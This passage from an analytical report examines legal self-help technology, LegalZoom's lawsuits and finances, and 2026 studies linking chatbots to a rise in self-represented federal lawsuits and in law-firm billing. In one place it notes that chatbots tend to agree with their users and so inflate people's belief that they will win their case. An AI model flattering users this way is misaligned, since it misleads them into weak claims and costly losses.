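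Large firms bought computerised research first because they could spread the cost over more lawyers. Small practices followed as personal computers replaced special terminals and state bar associations included cheaper research services with membership. In 2009 Google put court decisions online for free. Even so, in a 2021 survey of 891 British law firms reproduced in *Lawtech*, only 50.4% used legal research software, and 39.5% had no plans to. Some firms without the software presumably used free websites.

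There is little evidence on whether clients' bills fell after Lexis, because firms have rarely priced research separately. A search that had taken an afternoon could now take minutes, but a firm that billed by the hour earned nothing by stopping early. Careful lawyers also had to look for obscure cases once their opponents could find them.

Faster legal research didn't shrink the profession. The American Bar Association counted about 327,000 lawyers in 1970 and just over a million in 2000, while the US population grew by less than 40%. More regulation, more business and bigger law schools, rather than Lexis, probably explain most of that growth. Faster research also did little for people without lawyers, at least until free research sites arrived, and a tenant who finds the right case online still has to work out what to do with it.

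### Self-help books and software

John Wells's *Every Man His Own Lawyer*, a guide with sample forms, circulated widely in the nineteenth century, according to Markovich's *When technology & regulation clash* (2026). In the 1960s Norman Dacey's *How to Avoid Probate!* showed readers how to keep their estates out of probate, the court process that follows a death. Lawyers' groups tried to suppress the book, but the courts eventually held that publishing general legal information is protected speech, even when it includes practical steps and forms. Judge Kaplan relied on much the same distinction when he ruled against Upsolve in 2026.

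Nolo, a publisher founded in Berkeley in 1971, built a business on the permitted side of that line. Its first book explained how to get a divorce in California without a lawyer. By the 1990s, Nolo and Parsons Technology were selling legal guidance and forms as software. The Texas bar sued over such software and won at first, but the legislature then exempted software from the state's UPL rules, and the exemption still applies.

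A book costs far less than a lawyer, so readers who could follow the book saved money. Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Markovich writes that three-quarters of state court cases now include at least one person without a lawyer. This is weak evidence about the effect of books, because many of these people are defendants in debt or eviction cases who never chose to be in court.

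Markovich suggests that lawyers attack legal help offered outside law firms when they are short of work. Motoring clubs gave their members legal help in the early 1900s. Soon after the Great Depression began, the American Bar Association set up a committee on unauthorised practice, and a wave of lawsuits all but ended the service. LegalZoom faced class actions around the time of the financial crisis of the late 2000s. The pattern is suggestive, but lawyers also resisted Dacey's book in the prosperous 1960s, and Markovich heads a trade association for companies that sell legal technology to the public.

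### LegalZoom in court

LegalZoom did for legal forms what TurboTax had done for tax returns (Parloff, *Can software practice law?*, 2011). The company was founded in 1999 and launched its website in 2001. Customers chose a document, such as a will or the papers for a new company, and answered a questionnaire. The software put their answers into a template, and they paid a fee for the result.

In early 2010, customers in Missouri sued LegalZoom for a refund of every fee it had collected in the state. They cited a cease-and-desist letter that North Carolina's bar had sent the company, according to the ABA Journal's *Suit Claims LegalZoom's Document Prep Is Unauthorized Practice*. That December, the court let them sue on behalf of all the company's Missouri customers, as ElderLawAnswers reported in *Missouri Court Certifies Unauthorized Practice of Law Class-Action Against LegalZoom*.

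In *Janson v. Legalzoom.com, Inc* (2011), Judge Nanette Laughrey denied LegalZoom's request for judgment without a trial on the main claims. Missouri lets anyone sell a blank form, but Laughrey saw little difference between LegalZoom's service and a lawyer who asks a client questions and then writes the document. Using a computer "does not change the essence of this transaction", she wrote, as quoted in *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice* (2011) on Eric Goldman's blog.

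The ruling depended partly on the work of LegalZoom's employees, who programmed the questionnaire and checked finished documents for spelling mistakes and inconsistencies, but not for whether the customer had picked the right document. Because they had no licence, the court saw a clear risk that "incompetent or unreliable persons" would serve the public. Gillian Hadfield, who also criticises the ban on outside ownership of law firms, objected in Truth on the Market's *Gillian Hadfield on Evidence-based Regulation for Law* (2011), pointing out that the case had not yet gone to trial. The reasoning also gives companies an odd incentive not to employ people to catch mistakes, since doing so makes a service look more like an unlicensed law office.

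The two sides settled just before the trial. LegalZoom agreed to compensate its Missouri customers and kept the right to sell documents there, according to the ABA Journal's *LegalZoom Can Continue to Offer Documents in Missouri Under Proposed Settlement*. A year earlier, it had promised Washington State's attorney general that it wouldn't give individual advice on its forms. It had also agreed not to compare its prices with lawyers' fees unless it told customers it was not a substitute for a law firm.

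In North Carolina, LegalZoom sued the state bar in 2011 after the bar objected to its plan to sell subscriptions that gave customers access to lawyers (*Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against LegalZoom*, 2019). In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court strengthened LegalZoom's position when it ruled, in a case about the state's dental board, that members of a profession who control their own regulator can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises them. Lawyers control most of the state bars that regulate them. LegalZoom and the North Carolina bar settled later in 2015.

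Curl and colleagues describe the settlement as a win for the bar because LegalZoom had to accept conditions. Markovich describes it as a win for LegalZoom, which stayed in the state and launched its subscription plan with the support of new legislation. Markovich's description seems more accurate, since LegalZoom got what it had sued for.

Trademark lawyers in California sued over LegalZoom's trademark service in 2017, and a customer in New Jersey brought a class action in 2024. Markovich thinks later disputes came to little. One reason is another Supreme Court decision, from 2011, which let companies require customers to give up class actions and arbitrate their complaints individually. LegalZoom put such a clause in its terms as it settled the big cases. South Carolina's highest court has found the company's practices lawful, but the ruling applies only in that state. Elsewhere LegalZoom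 is safe partly because its customers can't easily sue together, and someone who overpaid $200 for a form has little reason to sue alone.

### From documents to lawyers by subscription

Rules against the unauthorized practice of law generally stop LegalZoom from giving legal advice itself, so it sells access to independent lawyers. More than 1,000 of them answer subscribers' questions and review their documents, according to LegalZoom's *Form 10-K* for 2025. The company pays them a monthly fee for each member of its legal plans, and they can offer members further work at a discount. Since September 2021 it has also owned a law firm in Arizona, which mostly handles trademarks and patents.

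The lawsuits may have sped up this change, since some settlements required LegalZoom to give customers free access to its lawyer plans. Money was probably a stronger reason, because a subscription brings in a fee every year and people rarely form a company twice.

LegalZoom (2026) reported revenue of $756.0 million for 2025, up 11%, and a net profit of $15.4 million. By then it had formed more than five million businesses. Yet its revenue was less than 0.2% of what American legal businesses took in that year, and some of it came from services such as mail handling and bookkeeping. The latest quarter, from LegalZoom's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), looks weaker:

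| July to September 2026 | Amount | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $195 million | +3% |
| Revenue from subscriptions | $140 million | +11% |
| Revenue from one-off purchases | $55 million | −14% |
| Businesses formed | about 110,000 | −13% |
| Subscriptions held | about 1.9 million | −5% |

LegalZoom doesn't give its number of customers in these results, and one customer can hold several subscriptions. Subscription revenue rose while the number of subscriptions fell, partly because the company raised its prices for compliance filings and for acting as a registered agent, which accepts a business's official mail and court papers. It expects total revenue of about $800 million in 2026.

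Services that involve people now bring in 49% of LegalZoom's revenue. The figure includes opening customers' post, so the lawyers' share must be smaller. Jeff Stibel, the chief executive, calls human service "the truly defensible position" as AI changes the do-it-yourself products. In August the company cut its workforce by 13% and lowered its revenue forecast, blaming a shift away from traditional web search (LegalZoom, 2026). Some people who would once have searched Google for "how to form an LLC" (a simple kind of company) may now get all the help they need from a chatbot, but the company's accounts don't distinguish them from people who never saw its advertisement.

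### Why small practices survived

LegalZoom's questionnaires followed fixed rules, so they worked only when customers already knew which document they needed. *Lawtech* concluded that, as of the early 2020s, software could fully replace a lawyer only for very simple tasks, such as a standard will or the papers for a small company. Much of a small practice's income comes from divorces, injuries, criminal charges and other matters where someone has to negotiate or appear in court.

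Small practices could also use the same technology. In a 2018 British survey of ten technologies, automated document drafting was the only one that more firms serving individuals used (25%) than firms serving large businesses (11%). LegalZoom sends clients to small practices, since its subscribers can hire the lawyers they consult.

The evidence on price is poor. LegalZoom says it charges much less than traditional lawyers, and its average subscription brought in about $270 a year in mid-2026, less than a small-firm lawyer charges for an hour. But there seems to be no reliable record of what solo lawyers charged for a simple will before and after LegalZoom arrived. The average hourly rate in Clio's data has risen roughly in line with inflation since 2017, so lawyers' time did not get cheaper after inflation.

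The number of lawyers kept rising, though more slowly, from just over a million in 2000 to about 1.3 million in the mid-2020s. Since 2010 it has grown only about as fast as the population. LegalZoom is too small to explain much of that slowdown. The high cost of law school and the financial crisis are more likely causes.

LegalZoom probably increased access to legal services for people starting businesses, some of whom would have gone without any legal structure. It did much less for people facing eviction or a debt claim. The Legal Services Corporation's estimate of unmet need among low-income Americans rose between 2017 and 2022.

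### What happened with tax returns

Tax preparation is a useful comparison because the law has barely restricted it. Anyone may prepare federal tax returns for money without a licence, although some states have their own rules. TurboTax went on sale in the 1980s, and soon every household with a computer could use similar software.

Even so, paid preparers kept more than half the market. Taxpayers prepare somewhat under half of electronically filed individual returns themselves, judging by Internal Revenue Service counts from recent filing seasons. The Government Accountability Office estimated that paid preparers completed 56% of returns for 2011, and their share had been around half in the early 1990s, when few people used software. So software seems mostly to have replaced preparing returns by hand. More than 700,000 people hold the identification number that paid preparers need. H&R Block,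 the largest chain, sells software as well as appointments, and TurboTax's owner now sells help from live experts, much as LegalZoom does.

Many people with simple returns still pay a preparer, so difficulty can't be the only reason people hire one. Some want reassurance, and others want a person to deal with any letter from the tax office. Fees are hard to compare over time because the tax code keeps changing, so there is no clear evidence that software made paid preparation cheaper. People who switched to software from a preparer presumably saved money, while those who had done their returns by hand mainly saved time.

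Several features of tax made self-preparation easy, and few legal problems have all of them. Everyone uses the same federal forms and sends them to one agency, which usually has no reason to dispute them. Employers and banks supply most of the numbers, and the software does the arithmetic. If something is wrong, the taxpayer normally gets a letter and a chance to correct it.

| Task | Standard form | One office receives it | Opponent |
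|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | Yes | Yes, plus the state's | Rarely |
| Forming a company | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trademark application | Yes | Yes | Sometimes a rival business |
| Simple will | Partly | No, not until death | Rarely |
| Divorce that both spouses want | Yes, but it varies by court | Yes | Only if they fall out |
| Immigration application | Yes | Usually | No, but an official can refuse |
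| Answer to a debt claim | In some states, such as New York | Yes | Yes |
| Custody dispute | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Forming a company is the closest match, and LegalZoom built its business on that work. An office that receives a standard form can also make it easy enough that people don't need to buy help with it. LegalZoom lists free state websites for forming a business among the threats to its own business.

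Nobody sends a letter pointing out a mistake in a will, as the tax office does with a tax return. People usually discover the mistake after the person who made the will has died, when it is too late to ask what they meant. An immigration applicant does get a reply, but it may be a refusal, which does far more harm than a corrected tax bill.

Software can help someone fill out the form to answer a debt claim, as it does with tax forms. But the debt buyer can then produce records, dispute the defendant's dates or ask for judgment without a trial, and a questionnaire written in advance can't respond to any of these. A chatbot can at least read the debt buyer's reply and suggest what to say next, which neither LegalZoom's questionnaire nor early versions of TurboTax could do.

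## Whether self-help with chatbots replaces lawyers or adds new claims

Nobody knows how many of Nolo's readers or LegalZoom's customers would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Chatbots raise the same question, but there is better evidence on it, because American federal courts have recorded for decades which parties had lawyers. Three studies from 2026 use those records to see what changed after ChatGPT appeared.

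### Hire a lawyer, go alone or drop the claim

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, describe the choice with a simple model. All three work for micro1, which makes tests of AI systems, including three legal tests that the paper cites. Their findings about the courts don't depend on those tests.

In the model, someone with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, pursue it alone or drop it. A lawyer charges a fee but is more likely to win. Pursuing the claim alone takes effort, mostly for drafting documents. The expected payoff of either option is the value of the claim times the chance of winning, minus the fee or the effort. Dropping the claim has a payoff of zero. The person picks the option with the highest payoff.

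Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer charges $5,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person without one wins 30% of the time and puts in effort they value at $1,500. Self-representation is worthwhile only if 30% of the claim is at least $1,500, which requires a claim of at least $5,000. The lawyer's fee is $3,500 more than the value of that effort, and having a lawyer raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points, so hiring one is better only for claims above $11,667. People with claims between $5,000 and $11,667 would therefore represent themselves.

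If a chatbot cuts the value of the effort needed to go alone to $300, it becomes worthwhile for people to bring claims worth $1,000 to $5,000 that they would not have brought before. A lawyer now costs $4,700 more than going alone, which pays off only for claims above $15,667, so people with claims worth $11,667 to $15,667 go alone instead of hiring one.

| Value of the claim | Expected gain with a lawyer | Alone, without AI | Alone, with AI | What the person does |
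|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | −$3,200 | −$600 | $600 | Used to drop it, now sues alone |
| $8,000 | −$200 | $900 | $2,100 | Sues alone either way |
| $13,000 | $2,800 | $2,400 | $3,600 | Used to hire a lawyer, now sues alone |
| $20,000 | $7,000 | $4,500 | $5,700 | Hires a lawyer either way |

People pursue a claim without a lawyer when d/π_S ≤ v ≤ (p − d)/(π_L − π_S). Here v is the value of the claim, p is the lawyer's price, d is the effort of pursuing the claim alone in money terms, and π_L and π_S are the chances of winning with and without a lawyer.

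In the example, the new claims and the claims taken from lawyers each cover a $4,000 range only because of the numbers chosen. If people suing alone won only 10% of the time, nobody would sue alone without AI. With AI, people with claims worth $3,000 to $8,333 would sue for the first time, and only those with claims worth $8,333 to $9,400 would leave their lawyers. So the worse people do without a lawyer, the more likely it is that extra self-represented cases are new claims. That matters for federal court, where people without lawyers do very badly.

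The model also shows how people can lose more often without being worse off. The person with the $13,000 claim halves their chance of winning by going alone, but saves enough to come out $800 ahead on average.

That holds only if people know their chances of winning. Suppose a chatbot convinces the person with the $20,000 claim that they would win half the time alone. They would then expect $9,700 from doing so, more than the $7,000 they could expect with a lawyer, when the true figure is $5,700. The model also leaves out what each new claim costs the other side and the court. It covers only people who sue, not people like the woman in New York with the credit card debt, who loses $3,000 if she does nothing.

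### More people suing on their own

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied about 4.6 million federal civil cases. Both are doctoral students, Anand Shah at MIT and Joshua Levy at the University of Southern California. They left out prisoners' petitions and mass lawsuits, which can swamp everything else. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues report, complaints over one brand of military earplug made up 90% of the federal cases that people outside prison filed without a lawyer. (Years here are the courts' fiscal years, which end in September.)

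People without lawyers were consistently involved in about 11% of these cases from 2005 to 2022. The share was 11.4% in 2023, 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of cases involving them rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counts 29,323 for 2026 as of May. At that pace, the full year would reach at least 44,000.

Nearly all of the growth comes from plaintiffs without lawyers. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Federal records therefore give no sign that chatbots are getting more defendants to respond, but ordinary debt and eviction claims mostly go to state courts, so federal records would miss most of any such effect there.

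In all but six states, the 2025 figure was higher than in any year before ChatGPT, so a local policy can't explain the rise. Shah and Levy sorted 86 categories of case by how often people had represented themselves in the past. The share rose sharply in the half where this was already common, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. It barely moved in the other half, which includes patents, product liability and insurance.

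Filing a case in federal court costs $405 with or without a chatbot, and state-law disputes must usually be worth more than $75,000 to be heard there. In the example above, adding this fee would raise the smallest claim worth pursuing alone from $1,000 to $2,350.

Vermont has the clearest example of new claims. Immigrants who have waited too long for a decision on a green card or citizenship can ask a federal judge to order the government to decide. From 2023, online groups shared instructions for doing this in Vermont, whose small court moves quickly. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024. Most of these people would probably have kept waiting if a lawsuit had cost thousands of dollars. One widely shared Reddit guide described having Microsoft Copilot draft the petition and paying a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to polish it. In that case, using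 a chatbot led to both a new claim and a small job for a lawyer. Vermont accounts for less than half a percentage point of the national share, so the national rise doesn't depend on it.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings by the director of the Miami Law & AI Lab, found much the same rise. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers had been growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and grew by about 3 points a year afterwards, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of 2025. There was no clear jump when ChatGPT came out, but the share climbed faster as more people used chatbots. This pattern would be expected if chatbots caused the rise, but also if the cause were anything else that grew gradually over the same years.

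### A comparison with prisoners

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. Zhang and colleagues tried to account for some of those changes by using prisoners as a comparison group. Prisoners sue in the same courts, before the same judges and clerks, but most of them can't freely use a chatbot. If a new filing rule, a backlog or a change in how clerks record cases had raised the self-represented share, it should have affected both groups. So the researchers compared the change in that share outside prison with the change among prisoners in the same district, across 89 districts from 2010 to 2025, a method called difference-in-differences.

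Compared with 2022, the gap had changed by 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. The prisoners' share had been falling by about 0.2 points a year for a decade, which would have changed the gap even without AI. Removing that earlier trend leaves 5.7 of the 6.6 points.

Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group. About nine in ten already represent themselves, so their share has little room to rise. An analysis using odds instead of percentages, which is less affected by this ceiling, still shows a clear rise. But the design can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of other causes that affect only people outside prison, such as credit card debt.

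The pattern across kinds of case is more telling. The table shows how often the plaintiff had no lawyer:

| Kind of case | 2010–2022 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% | +12.4 |
| Other federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% | +10.3 |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% | +4.5 |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% | +2.5 |
| Torts (injuries and other wrongs) | 7.9% | 10.3% | +2.4 |
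| Labour | 2.9% | 4.4% | +1.5 |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% | +0.5 |
| Social Security | 6.4% | 4.0% | −2.4 |

Self-representation has increased most in cases where the plaintiff has to write a complaint that connects a story to a law, which chatbots do well. In Social Security appeals, representatives with legally capped fees handle most claims, so people have less reason to represent themselves. Immigration doesn't fit this pattern, since the self-represented share fell from 27.5% to 24.7%. But a change in enforcement policy flooded that category with petitions from people in immigration detention in 2025.

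### Debt, weaker enforcement and AI detectors

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy attribute to AI a rise that could have other causes. Shah and Levy call their work descriptive and don't claim to have identified a causal effect, but they think the figures are hard to explain without AI.

The response's main alternative explanation is economic hardship. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more people were falling behind on their loans. People who can't pay get sued, and they can't afford lawyers either. According to Georgetown Law, federal filings by people without lawyers grew by 42% between 2008 and 2012, during and after the last big recession. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes the same point in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*,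 which reports growth of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. The two figures probably cover different cases.

Much of this objection doesn't fit the court records. In the series that Zhang and colleagues use, the share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, even during the recession. The recent rise is about twice the width of that range. Hardship should also have produced more self-represented defendants, but their number fell. Poorer plaintiffs don't seem to be driving the growth either. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs whom courts excused from paying the filing fee in advance dropped from 42.3% to 35.9%. Since the total grew by about 55%, the number of fee waivers still rose by roughly 30%. Poorer people are therefore suing more too, but the increase is smaller than among other self-represented plaintiffs.

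Weaker federal enforcement is harder to rule out as a cause of the growth in self-representation. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation and lost 70% of its lawyers. When agencies stop suing on people's behalf, more people may sue for themselves, and self-representation grew most in civil rights cases.

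The timing doesn't show how much of the rise came from chatbots and how much from weaker enforcement. More than half of the rise in the raw share since 2023 had happened by September 2024, before the change of administration. But less than a quarter of the rise relative to prisoners had happened by then, and most of it came in 2025. The comparison with prisoners can't separate the two causes either. Some of the 2025 increase may well be due to the change of administration, but no study has worked out how much.

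Georgetown Law also distrusts the software that Shah and Levy used to detect AI writing. They ran 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. Georgetown Law points out that the study Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy didn't test it on legal text, and that detectors can wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers.

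False alarms on legal writing seem rare, since the detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints in Shah and Levy's sample that date from 2019 to 2022. The 18% figure, however, rests on 36 complaints out of 200, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 13% to 24%. Georgetown Law and others have described the sample as filings by people without lawyers, but it also includes lawyers' complaints and probably overrepresents them. It shows that AI writing has reached federal complaints in general, but is weak evidence of how many people without lawyers use it.

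Detectors can be very unstable. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between prisoners and everybody else, which uses no detector.

### State courts and small claims

Federal courts handle only a small share of American disputes. About 20 million civil cases begin in the United States each year, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). The 41,490 self-represented federal cases in 2025 would be about 0.2% of that total.

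Stanford researchers looked for AI writing in complaints from four state courts. Ordinary detectors did badly on legal text, so the researchers built a test from filings in Charlotin's database, whose invented cases leave little doubt that somebody used AI. They then estimated how many new complaints resemble those filings more than they resemble complaints from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the share was also above a third in San Francisco. These figures exclude debt collection cases.

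The researchers consider their method conservative. People caught citing invented cases are presumably careless users, and careful users' complaints may look different. But knowing how someone drafted a complaint doesn't show whether, without AI, they would have sued at all or hired a lawyer.

Small claims courts are a better test of whether chatbots bring in small new claims. Zhang and colleagues found no rise in small claims filings up to mid-2025 in California, where lawyers generally can't appear at the hearing and the complaint is a one-page form. They argue that easier drafting changed nothing because drafting was never the obstacle there.

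That is convincing within its scope, but it counts against the broader hope that chatbots will lead people to bring new claims. If chatbots were telling many people that a landlord or an employer owed them money, some of those people should have turned up in small claims court. Perhaps they sent a better letter and settled by email, or perhaps the chatbots hadn't yet told enough people. A project in the Los Angeles Superior Court may help explain what happens. Its purpose is to find out which AI tools and digital services work for court users, and under what conditions (Stanford University, 2026).

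### How the cases end

Shah and Levy also compared outcomes before and after capable chatbots arrived. Among recent cases, only the quick ones have finished, so the researchers limited the comparison, for every year, to cases that ended within 180 days of filing.

| Outcome of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days | Before AI | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | 60% | 63% |
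| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Georgetown Law's summary of these figures stresses that people without lawyers now lose less and settle more, but omits the rise in dismissals. Law360 Pulse describes the outcomes as largely unchanged, which is also Shah and Levy's own view. A dismissal usually leaves a plaintiff with nothing, as a loss does. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76%, a small improvement at best.

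Even that may come from a change in who is in the figures. Defendants were the only unrepresented side in about 18% of these cases before 2023 and in about 9% by 2025. Defendants can't have a claim of their own dismissed, so when they do badly, it is recorded as a loss. With fewer unrepresented defendants, the share of losses would fall even if nobody's chances had changed.

The counts may matter more than the shares. Settlements in self-represented cases rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. That is a gain for people who would otherwise have dropped their claims, but those who would otherwise have hired lawyers may have settled for less than they could have got. The court records don't give settlement amounts.

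Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period, using a sample from 12,842 self-represented complaints in civil rights and other statutory cases. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on how even its sentence lengths were, how many words it used that AI systems favour, and how varied its vocabulary was. Some complaints scored highly before ChatGPT existed, so the useful figure is the increase above that level, which was 13.9% of complaints that people wrote freely instead of filling in a court's form.

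The AI-flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words compared with 4.4 in the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and more of them ended before the defendant answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Among cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases (about 3 of 47) and 8.4% of the others (about 28 of 333). These rates look high next to Shah and Levy's because they exclude cases without a clear judgment, and they rest on too few wins to show that AI made any difference to winning.

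The gap in dismissals is more solid, but two problems affect it in opposite directions. The flagged complaints tend to be more recent, since AI use kept growing, and only finished cases count. Recent cases that have already finished must have finished quickly, often by dismissal, which could make AI-flagged complaints look worse than they are. The method also inevitably labels some human writers as AI users and misses people who used a chatbot discreetly. This mixes the two groups and would tend to hide part of any real difference.

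The gap also doesn't mean that using AI harms a given case. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the effort of writing a complaint used to screen out weak claims, and that chatbots have removed that screen. A lawyer would also have told some people that they had no case, whereas chatbots tend to agree with their users, so in terms of the model, people overestimate their chance of winning alone. Under either explanation, AI changes which claims reach court more than it changes how well any one claim does.

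Two examples in Law360 Pulse show that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would have done without it. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, wanted to sue four universities for alleged racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations and none took the case, so he and his son used AI to draft complaints they couldn't otherwise have brought. They have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. James Tyminski, who defends businesses in Ohio, describes an opponent without a lawyer who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, apparently written with AI. The court threw out the case. Tyminski thinks a lawyer would have won her something, so she may have lost money by relying on a chatbot.

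The extra cases make work for courts whether or not they succeed. Shah and Levy counted the entries on each case's docket, the court's running list of filings, orders and hearings, in its first 180 days. They had full data for 54 of the 94 federal districts. By the spring of 2025, the average self-represented case had 23.3 entries, up from 16.9 before AI. Cases with lawyers on both sides averaged 22.5, up from 18.2. The number of self-represented cases also rose, so their total entries in the average court were up by 158%.

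This looks like the escalation Curl and colleagues predict, in which cheaper drafting leads both sides to file more. So far the cases haven't taken longer to finish, so judges and their staff have handled the extra work. Some courts have responded with rules on AI in filings, but these rules can't reduce the number of people who want to sue.

### Whether lawyers are losing work

If chatbots were mainly replacing lawyers, cases in which both sides have lawyers should be falling. The three studies report different trends in these cases because they use different baseline years. Zhang and colleagues find 21% more of them in 2025 than in 2022, but 2022 was a low year, and the total is still 3% below 2019. Cohen-Sasson finds that the quarterly average was 3.2% lower after ChatGPT's release than from 2008 until then. Shah and Levy call the number essentially constant. None of the studies finds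 the steep drop that large-scale replacement would produce.

Replacement could still be happening on a smaller scale, though. The growth in self-represented cases since 2022 is about 19,000 a year, compared with about 205,000 cases in 2025 in which everyone had a lawyer. If a quarter of those 19,000 cases would otherwise have had lawyers, the number of fully represented cases would be only about 2% lower as a result. That number normally varies by much more than 2% from year to year.

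Most of the growth in cases without lawyers is in areas where many people already went without one, either because they couldn't afford a lawyer or because, like Zhong, they couldn't find one to take the case. Civil rights has long had many such people, and the rise in their share amounts to about 6,500 extra cases in 2025. The number of civil rights cases with lawyers also rose, according to Cohen-Sasson. People are most likely to have stopped using lawyers in contract disputes and torts, where nearly everyone used to have one. Those areas account for about 750 extra cases each.

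Newcomers also seem to account for more of the growth than people who sue repeatedly. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in it before, compared with 70.2% of other complaints. Some of those people may have sued elsewhere, or had a lawyer in an earlier case that the sample doesn't cover. Shah and Levy's early work on filers' names also suggests that existing filers are suing somewhat more often but account for little of the growth.

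Most legal help never involves a lawsuit, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at American households' spending on legal services, adjusted for price changes. This spending fell by about 0.3% a year from 2010 to 2019, but it was above that trend by 8.9% in 2022, 6.6% in 2023, 6.9% in 2024 and 12.1% in 2025. With prices accounted for, higher fees alone can't explain the increase. The researchers conclude that self-help seems to add to paid legal work instead of replacing it, though they accept that national totals can't show what any particular person would have bought.

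Total household spending on legal services is close to useless for judging whether chatbots have replaced lawyers in federal lawsuits. If all 19,000 extra plaintiffs had dropped a lawyer who would have charged $5,000, households would have spent $95 million less, which is under 0.1% of the more than $100 billion they spend on legal services each year. Even at $50,000 each, the drop would be less than 1%.

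The spending figures are more useful for the everyday questions people ask chatbots about wills, leases, deposits and employers. If many people were using chatbots instead of paying lawyers, household spending on lawyers should have dropped by now. Spending was already well above trend in 2021, so chatbots didn't start the increase. But it was further above trend in 2025 than in any earlier year, which makes it unlikely that chatbots are already replacing a large share of the lawyers households pay.

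## Whether savings inside law firms reach clients

People are evidently still paying lawyers, so it matters whether lawyers' own use of AI makes their services cheaper. In the trials, law students with AI usually finished their work sooner. Clients benefit only if their bills shrink too, and under hourly billing there are several reasons why saved time can fail to lower the bill, even when lawyers bill honestly. Nearly all the data on this come from firms that work for companies, which pay about two-thirds of America's legal bills.

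### Where a saved hour goes

Clients weren't paying for some of the hours that AI removes. Firms collect only 85.6% of the value of their associates' time on average, according to Thomson Reuters, and write off much of the rest. If an associate at $600 an hour spends ten hours on a memo, the firm records $6,000 of work and, at that rate, collects $5,136. If AI cuts the job to 8.56 hours and the client pays for all of them, the firm still collects $5,136. The associate saves almost an hour and a half, but the client pays the same amount, though the memo may arrive earlier.

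Lawyers fill other saved hours with new work. In *Pricing AI-driven legal services*, Josten (2024) remembers spending several billable hours checking the citations in a ten-page brief from printed books. Software later cut that to about 15 minutes, and lawyers found other work to do, often worth more to the client. Josten expects AI to have the same effect, because electronic research, the internet and laptops all saved lawyers time without hurting profits. This history of profits is hard to dispute, but if firms kept their profits by billing the freed hours to somebody, clients have little reason to expect smaller bills.

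Rate increases can also cancel out a client's savings. Suppose AI cuts the hours on a job by a fifth, which is within the range the trials found, while the firm's rate rises by 9% a year, about the pace at the Am Law 100 in 2025. After three increases, the client pays more for the job than before AI. But the client would have paid even more without the cut in hours, so a rising rate doesn't prove that the firm has kept the savings. Firms also began raising rates faster around 2022, when inflation had briefly outpaced their increases and very few lawyers had used a chatbot. Thomson Reuters finds that firm leaders seldom cite AI as a reason to charge more. They worry more about having to justify their current rates.

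Firms have not used AI to cut their costs either. Their technology spending rose 9.7% in 2025, and their spending on knowledge management (organising the firm's own know-how) has grown 37.2% since 2021, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026). The average firm also employed 2.9% more lawyers over 2025. Roberts and Wilkins write that at least fifteen of the Am Law 100 now pay first-year law students up to $50,000 to do public interest work for a summer, provided they come to the firm the following year. These firms wouldn't do this if they expected to need far fewer junior lawyers.

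Large firms may expect to need fewer junior lawyers eventually. In a survey by Citi and Hildebrandt Consulting, 86% of large firms planned to employ more associates through 2027, but only 35% planned to hire more first-years, according to Mealey's *Law Firms' Junior Roles At Risk From AI, Report Says*. Firms that plan to add associates but not more first-years presumably intend to hire lawyers trained elsewhere.

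### Fixed fees and discounts

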